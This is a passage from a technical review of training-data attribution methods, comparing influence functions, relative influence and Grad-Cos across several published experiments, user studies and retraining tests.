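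*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) avoids the inverse Hessian and reduces the computation needed for many test examples. It builds on MAGIC, which differentiates a test loss backwards through the entire training run. One such replay takes about as much computation as training and gives the influence of every training example on one test example. Because differentiation is linear, a replay can also process a weighted sum of many test losses. The method runs fewer replays than there are test examples, chooses the weights to make each replay as informative as possible, and estimates the individual scores from the results. The paper's two algorithms outperformed the available alternatives on a CIFAR-10 classifier and a 92-million-parameter language model. For ℓ-relative influence, however, every training example would also have to serve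 as a test example to obtain its self-influence, so the scores to estimate would form a full square matrix over the training set.

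## What relative influence returned in its first experiments

In 2020, Barshan and colleagues tested relative influence on three models that were small even then: a logistic regression for MNIST digits, a convolutional network with 24,234 parameters for CIFAR-10 photographs, and a recurrent network that predicts a surname's language. They measured how varied and typical the top-ranked training examples were, retrained the digit classifier without some of them, and judged others by eye.

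### Variety and typicality

For each of 10,000 test inputs, the experiments recorded which training example ranked first under influence and which ranked first under ℓ-relative influence, the version that divides influence by the square root of self-influence.

| | Influence | ℓ-relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST: distinct top examples | 2,704 | 8,776 |
| MNIST: mean probability of their labels | 0.168 | 0.938 |
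| CIFAR-10: distinct top examples | 2,279 | 8,336 |
| CIFAR-10: mean probability of their labels | 0.431 | 0.931 |

Influence ranked the same training image first for different test inputs more often than relative influence did. On MNIST, each top-ranked image came first for an average of 3.7 test inputs under influence and 1.1 under relative influence. On CIFAR-10, the averages were 4.4 and 1.2. Someone who uses influence to explain several predictions will therefore see the same images repeatedly.

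The probability that the trained model gives to a training example's own label shows how typical the example is. A low value means a label error, an odd image or a hard case. An average of 0.168 means that at least 66% of the values lie below 0.5, so most of the digits that influence returned as explanations were ones the model could not confidently recognize. The average was higher on CIFAR-10, perhaps because a convolutional network can fit unusual images that a linear classifier cannot.

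High values in this table don't make an explanation good, though. Picking one of MNIST's 60,000 training images at random for each test input would give about 9,200 distinct examples, more than relative influence did. Doing the same with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would give about 9,100. Random images would also have a high average probability, because an accurate model gives most training labels a high probability. The table shows that relative influence avoided constantly returning the same atypical images, but not that the images it returned instead were related to the test input.

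The low loss of these images also follows partly from the definition. In two-class logistic regression, the model's error on the training example is a factor of both influence and the square root of self-influence, so it cancels when one divides:

$$\frac{\mathcal{I}(z_{\text{test}}, z_i)}{\sqrt{\mathcal{I}(z_i, z_i)}} = y_{\text{test}}\, y_i \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \frac{x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x_i}{\sqrt{x_i^\top H^{-1} x_i}}.$$

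A training example whose label has a probability of 0.1 therefore has no advantage over one whose label has a probability of 0.99. With ten classes, dividing cancels the residual's length but not its direction. Since most training images have small residuals, most of the top-ranked images will too once length no longer affects the ranking.

### Retraining without the top example

Barshan and colleagues also took 100 MNIST test cases, removed the top-ranked training example for each, and retrained the logistic regression. Retraining measures the effect of each removal without relying on the formula that produced the ranking.

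| Average change after removal | Influence | Relative influence |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the test example | 0.0106 | 0.0086 |
| Parameters | 0.039 | 0.004 |
| Loss over the training set | 0.879 | 0.068 |

Removing the example that relative influence ranked first had 81 per cent of the effect on the test loss that removing influence's first-ranked example had, with about a tenth of the movement in the parameters and 8 per cent of the change in loss over the training set. The two constraints are meant to limit these side effects, so their small size mainly confirms that the linear approximations work for this model. The test loss result is more informative because it shows that, on average, relative influence didn't promote training examples that hardly affect anything. Dividing by the effect on the whole model can do that, as it did with the almost perfectly fitted example D in the two-parameter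 model.

The gap of 0.0020 in test loss could be due to chance. With 100 cases, it is at least two standard errors only if the case-by-case differences have a standard deviation of 0.01 or less, which is about the size of the average change itself. It would be unwise to rely on that gap or to treat 81 per cent as precise. The gap in parameter change is much more reliable, because it would still be at least two standard errors with a standard deviation of up to 0.175.

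Dividing the averages by each other approximates what the relative scores estimate. Per unit of parameter change, the test loss changed by 0.27 for influence and by about 2.2 for relative influence, an eightfold difference. Per unit of change in the training loss, it changed by 0.012 and 0.126, a tenfold difference. Averaging the 100 individual ratios could give a different answer, because a few cases with tiny denominators can dominate the average.

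Balkytė's master's thesis, *Influence functions* (2022), reports a similar test. She trained a logistic regression on MNIST, found the most influential training examples for 1,000 test images, and retrained without them. The loss rose from 1.567 to 1.599 when she chose the examples by influence, and to 1.577 when she chose them by relative influence. This agrees with the finding that examples chosen by relative influence matter less to the model as a whole. The support is weak, however, because 1.567 is a strangely high loss for MNIST, where assigning equal probability to all ten digits gives a loss of only 2.30.

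### Nearest neighbours and a Russian surname

Barshan and colleagues measured how much the examples returned by relative influence overlap with the test image's nearest neighbours, because nearest neighbours can be found without computing gradients or a Hessian. The overlap was 26 to 35 per cent on MNIST and 2.6 to 5.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

The difference between the data sets makes sense, because in logistic regression two images with similar pixels and similar residuals have similar gradients, whereas in the convolutional network the gradient depends on what happens in every layer. Even 2.6 per cent is far more than chance would produce, since a handful of neighbours is a tiny fraction of 50,000 images. The low overlap shows that relative influence is not just a nearest-neighbour search. It doesn't show that the examples it finds are better than the neighbours, since randomly chosen images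 would overlap with the neighbours even less.

Barshan and colleagues illustrate the recurrent network's results with the surname "Vasyukov". Surnames are convenient because a reader can see at once whether a training name shares an ending such as "-ov" with the test name. A single surname can show what a good or bad list looks like, but not how often either method produces one. The claim that relative influence gives "more intuitive" examples rests on cases like this, which the researchers inspected themselves, leaving a user study to others.

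### Later comparisons on other models

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) again found a gain in variety in *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, which compared the two scores on a classifier of dogs and fish built on Inception v3. Explanations based on relative influence used nearly four times as many distinct training images as those based on influence. They also measured the overlap between the explanations for pairs of test images, dividing the number of training images that the two explanations shared by the number that appeared in either. With two training images per explanation, this overlap averaged 0.14 for influence and 0.02 for relative influence.

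They also checked whether the training images were related to the test image. Their cosine similarity to the test image, computed from a pre-trained network's representations, averaged 0.74 for relative influence and 0.50 for influence. Choosing images at random could match the variety but would be unlikely to produce this difference.

Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024), in *AIDE*, add a test on a spam filter for text messages. They paired each of 100 test messages with its ten most similar and ten least similar messages, and checked whether similar messages received similar explanations. The correlation between message similarity and explanation similarity was stronger for relative influence than for influence. Explanations from influence shared the same outliers even when the messages were quite different.

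The same work contains the most damaging result for relative influence. The researchers planted rules in the training labels and checked that the filter had learned them. One rule was that French messages are spam. They added 110 French messages, labelling 88 as spam and deliberately labelling the other 22 as legitimate. For a French test message, a good explanation should include French spam among the most helpful examples and legitimate French messages among the most harmful. The other two rules concerned short messages with a question mark and messages with four digits in a row. The table gives the share of returned examples that fit each rule.

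| Planted rule | Helpful: influence | Helpful: relative | Harmful: influence | Harmful: relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.25 |
| Short with "?" | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Four digits | 0.85 | 0.31 | 0.86 | 0.15 |

Nematov and colleagues blame the way relative influence treats high-loss examples. The messages that reveal a rule have high losses because the labels conflict, and they argue that relative influence excludes such messages. In fact, it only removes the advantage of a long gradient, so a French message whose gradient points in the right direction could still rank first. The results still show that this correction can hide the examples a user needs. An outlier is a poor explanation for an ordinary test case but may be the best one for a test case that is unusual in the same way.

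Relative influence may also be less useful on deeper networks. Balkytė compared the top three training images under both scores on three networks trained on CIFAR-10. On a shallow convolutional network, the images from relative influence looked better to her. On EfficientNet and ResNet-50, which are much deeper, she found neither set easy to understand. Like the judgement she was checking, hers is one researcher's view of a few images. She also timed both scores without the factored approximations that make the denominators practical to compute. Relative influence took between 28 and 77 times as long as influence on these networks, and almost ten hours for one test image on ResNet-50.

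### What users made of the examples

Bhatt, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *DIVINE*, had the same users compare influence and relative influence with their own method, DIVINE, which selects training examples that are influential but differ from each other. They showed participants a clothing image from FashionMNIST that a convolutional network had misclassified, with the top three training images from each method, and asked which set was most useful for understanding the mistake. Half preferred DIVINE, 30 per cent preferred relative influence and 20 per cent preferred influence.

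Only ten people answered this question, and relative influence beat influence by three votes to two. They had degrees and experience in computer science, and they saw one image. The result is almost no evidence of which score people find more intuitive, and there seems to be no larger study comparing the two.

DIVINE also received some votes. For this image, influence and relative influence both returned training images that looked much like the test image and like each other. DIVINE's set included a coat, and one participant wrote that seeing the shapes of a shirt and a coat made the model's error obvious. Relative influence gives different test inputs different explanations, but its formula doesn't prevent the three images in one explanation from being near-copies.

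In a separate experiment, Bhatt and colleagues showed participants points in a plane, coloured by the class that a model predicted, and asked them to draw the boundary between the classes. With ten points chosen by DIVINE, the cosine similarity between the drawn and the true boundary averaged 0.99. With the ten most influential points it averaged 0.39, barely above the 0.33 for random points. Only ten people took each version of the task, and the results for influence varied widely between them. The experiment did not include relative influence, but a task like this would test whether its more typical examples help people predict what a model does.

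The user study in *AIDE* had 33 participants but did not compare methods. AIDE sorts influential examples into four groups, according to whether they help or harm the prediction and whether they share its label. Nematov and colleagues left out other methods because participants might guess which answer the researchers wanted, and a display with four groups carries more information. Among participants with advanced knowledge of machine learning, 88 per cent agreed that the examples helped them understand a correct prediction, and 69 per cent agreed for an ambiguous one. The study recorded opinions about one display and did not measure whether anyone understood the model better.

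*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives On Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023) reports interviews with machine-learning practitioners in high-risk fields, who mostly liked the idea of learning about a model through its training data. End users and developers had different priorities, which fits the distinction between a user who wants a typical example and a developer looking for a label error.

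People who like the idea of explaining predictions with training examples may still be unable to use those examples. In an experiment in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), users tried to identify misleading words that researchers had planted in film reviews. Those who saw only a list of influential training reviews spent the least time, mostly because they gave up early. They had to work out for themselves why a long review counted as influential. Relative influence might have shown them more typical reviews, but they would still have had to find the relevant words themselves.

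## Tests of whether the chosen examples resemble the test case

Hanawa and colleagues set three requirements that a similarity-based explanation should meet for any user, and automatically checked 14 relevance metrics against them. On average, relative influence did much better than influence, but Grad-Cos, the plain cosine of loss gradients, did better still. Relative influence also failed almost completely on photographs, and its theory does not explain why.

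### Three minimum requirements

The model randomization test checks whether a metric depends on the model. The metric ranks the training examples for a test example twice, once using the trained model and once using a model with random parameters. It passes if the two rankings are nearly uncorrelated. The cosine between raw pixels fails because it gives the same ranking both times, so an explanation based on it could not show anything about what the model has learned.

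The identical class test requires the top-ranked training example to have the label that the model predicted. Hanawa and colleagues argue that a user who reads "this is a cat because a similar image was a dog" will doubt the model even when its prediction is correct. They cite research on algorithm aversion, which found that people tend to stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake.

A metric could pass the class test by selecting the same cat for every test image of a cat. The identical subclass test is harder. Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned the original classes to two new classes, A and B, and trained a model on the new labels only. Class A might then contain cats, frogs and trucks. For a test image of a cat, the top-ranked training image must be another cat, although the model never received the label "cat". The test uses only correctly classified test examples. The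 random assignment prevents natural groupings, such as animals and vehicles, from raising a metric's score.

The subclass test makes sense only if a model trained on A and B still represents cats and frogs differently. Hanawa and colleagues checked this by plotting the networks' hidden representations. The subclasses formed fairly clear clusters for MNIST digits and for TREC, a set of questions sorted by topic, but only vague ones for CIFAR-10 photographs and AGNews, a set of news items. A low score on CIFAR-10 or AGNews may therefore be partly due to the model.

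The experiments also used two tabular data sets, Vehicle and Segment. On each of the six data sets, Hanawa and colleagues trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, none with more than about 31,000 parameters. For CIFAR-10 they also used the much larger MobileNetV2, but did not test influence or relative influence on it. They fitted each model to a random subset of the training data, ranging from 423 vehicles to 6,000 news items. They then drew 500 test examples, scored every training example in the subset against each one, and repeated the procedure ten times.

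### Average results

Influence and relative influence both passed the randomization test. The correlations between the two rankings ranged from −0.05 to 0.06 for influence and from −0.05 to 0.04 for relative influence. But the test is easy to pass, since a metric that gave each pair of examples a random number would also pass. The cosine between activations in the last hidden layer passed despite a correlation of 0.60 on one data set.

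The next table gives the average share of test examples that passed the other two tests.

| Metric | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.996 | 0.753 |
| Cosine of raw inputs | 0.669 | 0.621 |
| Cosine of last hidden layer | 0.888 | 0.636 |

Choosing a training example at random would score about 0.17 on the class test if the classes in each data set were equally common. Influence scored higher than this but lower than comparing raw inputs, which ignores the model. Normalizing the gradients helped whether or not the metric included the Hessian. The averages for Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos include MobileNetV2, but leaving it out barely changes the comparison.

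Influence functions seem to fail because they rank the same training example first for every test example. That training example would match the class of only one group of test examples, so the success rate would be 0.10 with ten equally common classes, 0.14 with seven and 0.25 with four. With neural networks, influence functions had success rates of 0.10 on CIFAR-10 and 0.09 on MNIST, which have ten classes, 0.15 on Segment, which has seven, and 0.24 on AGNews, which has four.

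Hanawa and colleagues confirmed this for the CIFAR-10 network. The same few training images, all with very long whitened gradients, ranked highest for test images of many different classes.

Users often see several examples, so Hanawa and colleagues also ran a stricter test in which all ten top-ranked examples must have the predicted class. Influence never scored above 0.24. On the CIFAR-10 network, Grad-Cos scored 0.92 and relative influence scored zero. Every metric did poorly on CIFAR-10 when all ten examples had to share the test photograph's subclass. Even Grad-Cos succeeded for only 1 per cent of test images on the small network. A user who wants ten similar photographs would probably get several unrelated ones from any of these metrics.

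### The collapse on photographs

The average of 0.779 for relative influence combines very different results. On the class test, relative influence scored 1.00 with a recurrent network on AGNews and 0.82 with a convolutional network on MNIST, but only 0.12 with a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where chance is about 0.10. Excluding the two CIFAR-10 models raises the average to 0.91.

The choice of matrix may be part of the explanation. Hanawa and colleagues used the Hessian for the ℓ-relative score, but the original score uses the Fisher matrix, as *TLXML* (2025), a paper on influence functions for meta-learning, notes. Hanawa and colleagues also tested the Fisher kernel from Khanna and colleagues' *Interpreting Black Box Predictions Using Fisher Kernels* (2019), which has the same formula as influence but uses the Fisher matrix. In an appendix, they report its cosine version, which is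 ℓ-relative influence in its original form. The table compares the three cosines on the class test.

| Data and model | With Hessian | With Fisher matrix | With neither (Grad-Cos) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGNews, recurrent network | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| AGNews, logistic regression | 0.97 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| MNIST, logistic regression | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
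| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | 0.12 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The difference for the convolutional networks could be real, because the Fisher matrix and the Hessian differ in a network with several layers. But in logistic regression the two matrices are equal, even if the model fits badly or training stops early, so their columns should be identical. For CIFAR-10, they contain 0.13 and 0.99. The difference has the opposite sign for AGNews, so the Fisher matrix isn't consistently better.

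The calculations must therefore have differed in some other way. Hanawa and colleagues don't report how much damping they used, how they inverted the matrices for the small models, or whether their Fisher matrix averages over labels drawn from the model, so the possible explanations below are inferences from their results.

Heavy damping of the Fisher matrix alone cannot explain the gap, because it would have brought the Fisher kernel close to Grad-Dot. With logistic regression on CIFAR-10, Grad-Dot scored 1.00 and the Fisher kernel scored 0.20. Hanawa and colleagues may have used the empirical Fisher, which averages over the observed labels and differs from the Hessian even in logistic regression. If so, they must have damped it somewhat. With only 5,000 training images for about 31,000 parameters, an undamped empirical Fisher generally gives all the training gradients the same whitened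 length. The Fisher kernel and its cosine version would then rank the images identically, but they scored 0.20 and 0.99.

The failure of the Hessian version suggests that it had too little damping. With enough damping, the whitened cosine would have approached Grad-Cos and passed almost every time. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar brightness, so the training images vary little in their fine detail. The inverse Hessian magnifies directions with little variation, and two photographs of cats needn't agree in them, so the ranking could be close to random with respect to class. Running the researchers' published code with several amounts of damping would be a simple way to test this.

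The examples printed by Hanawa and colleagues are another reason to treat these results with caution. They show the top-ranked news item for each of four AGNews test items, using the recurrent network. For three of the four, the item ranked highest by Hessian-based relative influence was of the wrong class. For instance, the top-ranked item for a headline about IBM hiring workers, which the network had classified as business, was a world-news headline about Yasser Arafat's medical records. The reported success rate for this network is 1.00, so the printed examples and the success rate can hardly come from the same calculation.

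Over the twelve smaller models, Fisher-based ℓ-relative influence averages 0.96 on the class test and 0.71 on the subclass test, compared with 0.996 and 0.77 for Grad-Cos. Grad-Cos's advantage on the class test shrinks from 0.22 to 0.04. The poor average for relative influence is probably due more to how Hanawa and colleagues computed it than to normalizing influence.

### Why Grad-Cos finds the right class

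Hanawa and colleagues explain the success of Grad-Cos with logistic regression. An example's loss gradient is the outer product of its residual $r$ and its input $x$, so the dot product of two gradients is

$$\langle g, g'\rangle = \sum_c r_c\, r'_c\, \langle x, x'\rangle = \langle r, r'\rangle\,\langle x, x'\rangle.$$

The length of each gradient is $\|r\|\,\|x\|$. Dividing by both lengths gives

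$$\text{Grad-Cos}(z, z') = \cos(r, r')\,\cos(x, x').$$

The residual is negative at the example's label and positive or zero everywhere else. If two examples have the same label, every term in $\langle r, r'\rangle$ is positive or zero, and so is the cosine. If their labels differ, the terms for those two labels are negative or zero, which can make the cosine negative.

The earlier test image, whose predicted label is "cat", has residual $(-0.3, 0.2, 0.1)$. That residual has a cosine of 0.996 with the residual of a training cat, $(-0.4, 0.3, 0.1)$, and −0.84 with the residual of a training dog, $(0.3, -0.4, 0.1)$. If the dog's picture closely resembles the test image, with an input cosine of 0.9, and the cat's picture hardly does, with an input cosine of 0.1, Grad-Cos gives the cat 0.10 and the dog −0.75.

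One can show that the label matters even more than Hanawa and colleagues' argument suggests. Divide each residual by the model's error on that example, which doesn't change the cosine. The result has −1 at the label and non-negative numbers that add up to 1 at the other classes, so its length is at most $\sqrt2$. For two examples with the same label, the dot product is at least 1, and the cosine is therefore at least $1/2$. For two examples with different labels, only the remaining classes can contribute positive terms. If $u$ and $u'$ are the non-negative parts, then

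$$\cos(r, r') \le \frac{\|u\|\,\|u'\|}{\sqrt{1+\|u\|^2}\,\sqrt{1+\|u'\|^2}} \le \frac12,$$

because neither $u$ nor $u'$ can be longer than 1. Apart from ties, the cosine of the residuals alone ranks every training example with the predicted label above all the others. It would pass the class test without comparing the inputs at all.

This supports the objection that the class test favors metrics that use the label. The loss gradient depends on the label, whereas the cosine similarity of raw pixels or hidden activations does not. A metric could also pass by choosing at random among the training examples with the right label. Grad-Cos's near-perfect score is therefore weak evidence that the examples it chooses resemble the test case.

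In Hanawa and colleagues' subclass test, the cosine of the residuals alone scored around chance, so the success of Grad-Cos must come from the rest of the gradient. The chance score is expected because, with only two classes, a residual always points along $(-1, 1)$ or $(1, -1)$, and the cosine between two residuals is exactly 1 or −1. The cosine therefore separates A from B but cannot distinguish a cat from a frog if both belong to A.

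Knowing the merged label still helps on the subclass test, because it rules out about half of the wrong answers. If the ten CIFAR-10 classes divide evenly between A and B, choosing a random image with the correct merged label would score 0.20. Grad-Cos scored 0.43 with the small convolutional network and 0.54 with MobileNetV2, so it did identify similar photographs, though far from reliably.

For logistic regression on the merged classes, Grad-Cos equals the cosine of the inputs, with a minus sign if the labels differ. When no input values are negative, the top-ranked example is the closest input with the predicted label. Grad-Cos scored 0.39 on CIFAR-10 and 0.72 on AGNews in this setting, compared with 0.31 and 0.53 for the cosine of raw inputs. Most or all of this improvement comes from excluding examples whose label differs from the predicted one.

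Another way to compare examples is the cosine of all their hidden activations in a neural network. On the subclass test, this measure averaged 0.74 across the seven neural networks, slightly above 0.72 for Grad-Cos on the same networks. The published averages, 0.738 for hidden activations and 0.753 for Grad-Cos, are in the opposite order because the Grad-Cos average also includes logistic regression models, which have no hidden layers. Hanawa and colleagues rejected the hidden-activation measure despite its subclass result because it failed the randomization test, with a correlation of 0.78 on MNIST.

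### Recovering training sentences

Pezeshkpour, Jain and colleagues (2021) ran related tests in *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP*. They adapted BERT, a language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative (using the SST-2 data set) and to decide whether one sentence follows from another (using MNLI). For most of the tests, they computed influence and its variants from the last layer alone.

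One of these tests uses a training example as the test example and checks whether the metric ranks that same example first. A variant removes one token (a word or part of a word) before the comparison, or one from each of the two sentences for MNLI. The table gives the percentage of examples for which the original came first.

| Test example | Influence | Relative influence | Grad-Cos | Cosine of representations |
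|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, unchanged | 0.01 | 95.8 | 95.9 | 100 |
| SST-2, token removed | 0.04 | 65.0 | 65.3 | 67.3 |
| MNLI, unchanged | 0.0 | 92.5 | 92.5 | 100 |
| MNLI, token removed | 0.02 | 32.6 | 32.8 | 38.1 |

Influence almost never recovered the original sentence, because the same few training examples with long gradients ranked first for every test example. This test shows the length problem most clearly, and correcting for gradient length largely solves it here. Unlike the class test, this test has an unambiguous right answer, so nobody has to decide which sentences count as similar.

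Given an exact copy of a training sentence, relative influence should always rank the original first, but it failed to do so for about 4 per cent of the film sentences. Grad-Cos failed for nearly the same share, while the cosine of representations, which ignores labels, found every original. The failures probably occurred because the copies carried the predicted label instead of the true one. If BERT misclassifies a training sentence, the copy and the original have opposite gradients in a two-class model, and the original ranks last. Pezeshkpour and colleagues don't discuss this, but a training error of about 4 per cent would explain the result.

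The Hessian made little difference in these experiments. Influence ranked training examples much as Grad-Dot did, and relative influence much as Grad-Cos did. The last-layer Hessian for a few thousand sentences may differ a lot from that of a whole network, so the Hessian could still matter in other settings. But there seems to be little reason to compute it when using BERT's last layer to find similar sentences.

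Pezeshkpour and colleagues also repeated the randomization test. On SST-2, the correlation between the rankings from the trained and random models was −0.30 for influence and −0.29 for Grad-Dot, but only −0.02 for the normalized metrics, relative influence and Grad-Cos. On MNLI, all four were close to zero. A clearly negative correlation still means the ranking depends on something other than what the model learned, so the normalized metrics did better on this test too.

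### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation is plausible if users find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Hanawa and colleagues describe the class and subclass tests as checks of plausibility and the randomization test as a check of faithfulness. They present all three as minimum requirements, so a metric could pass all three and still give poor explanations.

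The two aims can conflict. In Koh and Liang's experiment, some training images of dogs helped a network recognize a fish. A metric that returned one of those images would fail the class test even if the image did contribute to the prediction. A metric would also fail if it returned a mislabelled image of a frog that was the main reason a network recognized a cat. Hanawa and colleagues' argument from algorithm aversion explains why a company might not want to show such images to its customers, but it doesn't show that the images are wrong as explanations of the model.

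Convincing examples can still help a user understand a mistake. The network classified the headline about IBM hiring workers as business, but it belonged to science and technology. Grad-Cos explained the prediction with a business headline about IBM's third-quarter results. A reader can guess from this that the company's name misled the network, which the headline about Arafat would not suggest.

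But the derivation of Grad-Cos also raises doubts about its faithfulness. In two-class logistic regression, its score is the cosine similarity between the two inputs, with a sign that depends only on the labels. Two models with completely different parameters therefore rank the training examples identically when they predict the same label and in reverse order when they predict different labels. If a random model disagreed with the trained one on half of the test examples, the correlation between their rankings would be −1 on that half and 1 on the rest, for an average of zero. Grad-Cos could then pass the randomization test while using nothing from the model except its prediction.

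Hanawa and colleagues ran the randomization test on the original classes, usually more than two, so this calculation does not describe their results exactly. A deep network's gradient also contains far more information about the model. Still, an average correlation near zero is not enough to show that an explanation is faithful. Seldon follows Hanawa and colleagues in its documentation for a similarity-explanation tool, and says the tool finds images that are similar according to "how the model sees them". How far this is true of Grad-Cos depends on the model.

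A stronger check of faithfulness uses a pattern that the model is known to have learned. Models trained on MNLI often predict that one sentence follows from another because the two share many words. Pezeshkpour and colleagues took test pairs that BERT had misclassified for this reason and measured the word overlap between the two sentences in each top-ranked training pair. The overlap was 0.55 for relative influence and Grad-Cos and 0.56 for the cosine of representations. For influence it was 0.43, barely above the 0.40 for random training pairs. On this test, the same metrics that found similar examples also revealed the misleading pattern.

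Nematov and colleagues found the opposite in their study of class outliers, training examples with high loss that are hard to assign to a class. They compared influence and relative influence with TracIn and with Datamodels, a method that trains many models on different subsets of the data and fits a linear model to predict their output from the examples in each subset. The table gives relevance and correctness for explanations with two examples. Relevance is the examples' average similarity to the test image, measured on the dogs and fish. Correctness is the share of examples that fit a planted rule in the text messages.

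| Method | Relevance | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Datamodels | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| TracIn | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Relative influence | 0.74 | 0.20 |

Relative influence ranked first for relevance and last for correctness. The two results come from different tasks, so they do not show that greater relevance caused the lower correctness. TracIn also did poorly on correctness, without much gain in relevance.

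This result probably differs from Pezeshkpour and colleagues' because the models fitted the relevant training examples to different degrees. BERT easily classifies a pair of sentences that share many words and really do follow from each other, so the pair's loss is low and its gradient is short. Normalizing helps such pairs rank higher relative to outliers, but it lowers the rank of the examples that revealed the planted rules, because their conflicting labels gave them high losses.

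Nematov and colleagues designed AIDE to retain outliers when they resemble the test case. It first keeps only training examples with unusually large positive or negative influence. It then selects a few of these using a weighted sum of influence (weight 0.2) and similarity to the test example (weight 0.8), along with a term that rewards variety. An unusual training message can therefore appear in the explanation of a similarly unusual test message but is less likely to appear in other explanations.

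In Nematov and colleagues' tests with the planted rules, between 88 and 99 per cent of AIDE's supporting examples followed the rule, and between 80 and 90 per cent of its opposing examples broke it. Both shares were far higher than with relative influence. Part of this advantage again comes from the label, because AIDE looks for supporting examples only among messages with the same label as the test message, and for opposing examples only among the others. Since messages that follow a rule have one label by definition and messages that break it have the other, this restriction excludes many wrong answers before AIDE considers influence or similarity.

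## Whether the scores match what retraining does

A training example given as an explanation can resemble the test case without having changed the prediction. In many neural networks, even influence is a poor guide to what happens when the model is retrained without an example. Flat directions in the loss and early stopping contribute to the mismatch, and retraining from different random parameters can change the test loss more than removing one example does. Influence matches the effect of removing an example much better when the model has to stay close to its current parameters and predictions.

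### Depth, width and weight decay

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi asked whether Koh and Liang's good result for a small convolutional network extends to other networks. They started with the Iris data, a small set of flower measurements, for which they could invert the exact Hessian. They chose the test example with the highest loss and took the one-sixth of the training examples with the most influence on it. For each of these training examples, they continued training with only that example left out.

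Basu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.97 between predicted and actual changes for a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained with weight decay (a squared penalty on the parameters). Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so they added damping of 0.001, and the correlation fell to 0.51. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding depth also lowered it considerably. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian grew with depth, and they suspect that this high curvature makes the linear approximation less accurate.

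They then tested image classifiers by removing the 40 training images most influential for the test image with the highest loss. The table gives the rank correlations, with the networks ordered roughly by depth.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
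| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With weight decay, the correlation falls with depth on both data sets. Weight decay doesn't reliably improve the correlation, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 did better without it. Small differences in the table mean little because each entry describes one test image, and a rank correlation computed from 40 removals has a standard error of about 0.16. The correlation also varies with the test image, ranging from 0.38 to 0.92 for the small convolutional network with weight decay.

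On the small network, Basu and colleagues also removed 100 images with scores around the 30th percentile, a range Koh and Liang had not tested, and the correlation dropped sharply. Part of this drop is unsurprising, since these images have similar scores and are hard to rank.

The largest test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million photographs. For two random test images, the correlations between the influence scores and the retraining results were below 0.15. But when Basu and colleagues trained the same network for two more epochs without removing anything, the loss on one of the two images fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one photograph in 1.2 million could hardly have an effect that large. The retraining results therefore mostly reflected the two extra epochs of training, so the low correlations are weak evidence about the influence scores.

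### Five steps from retraining to influence

Bae and colleagues separated such side effects from real errors. They went from retraining from scratch to the influence formula in five steps and measured how far each step moved the network's outputs on the training data. The table gives the average distances for a multilayer perceptron on FashionMNIST clothing images, a ResNet-20 on MNIST and a two-layer transformer on newspaper text.

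| Step | Name | Perceptron | ResNet-20 | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the trained parameters | Warm-start gap | 2.968 | 4.433 | 57.9 |
| Penalize distance from them | Proximity gap | 0.385 | 4.061 | 30.8 |
| Preserve the old predictions instead of fitting the labels | Non-convergence gap | 0.408 | 4.940 | 61.7 |
| Linearize | Linearization error | 0.000 | 0.001 | 5.0 |
| Solve the equations approximately | Solver error | 0.007 | 0.002 | 3.3 |

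The warm-start gap arises because an overparameterized network has many minima. Training barely moves the parameters along flat directions, so their final values depend on their initial values. Damping causes the proximity gap, and the non-convergence gap is the side effect of further training seen on ImageNet.

Bae and colleagues call these three quantities gaps because each is the difference between the answers to two different questions. The other two, which come from linearization and the solver, are errors in answering a single question, and both are small in the table. For logistic regression, all five were zero to three decimals.

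Unlike Basu and colleagues, they found no strong relation between depth and any of the five quantities. They also found that the linearization error fell as the network became wider. The correlation with retraining could still be lower in wide networks, because it depends on all five quantities together. More damping reduces the linearization and solver errors but widens the proximity gap.

### The question that damped influence answers

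After the first three steps, what remains is a well-defined problem that Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function. For the removal of example $i$, its solution is

$$\theta^{\text{PB}}_{-i} = \arg\min_\theta\; \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n} D_j\big(f(x_j;\theta),\, f(x_j;\hat\theta)\big) - \frac1n\,\ell(z_i;\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2.$$

Here $\hat\theta$ are the parameters at which training stopped, whether or not they are optimal, and $f$ gives the network's outputs before the softmax. The Bregman divergence $D_j$ compares new outputs $f$ with old outputs $\hat f$. If $L(f, y_j)$ is the loss as a function of the outputs, then

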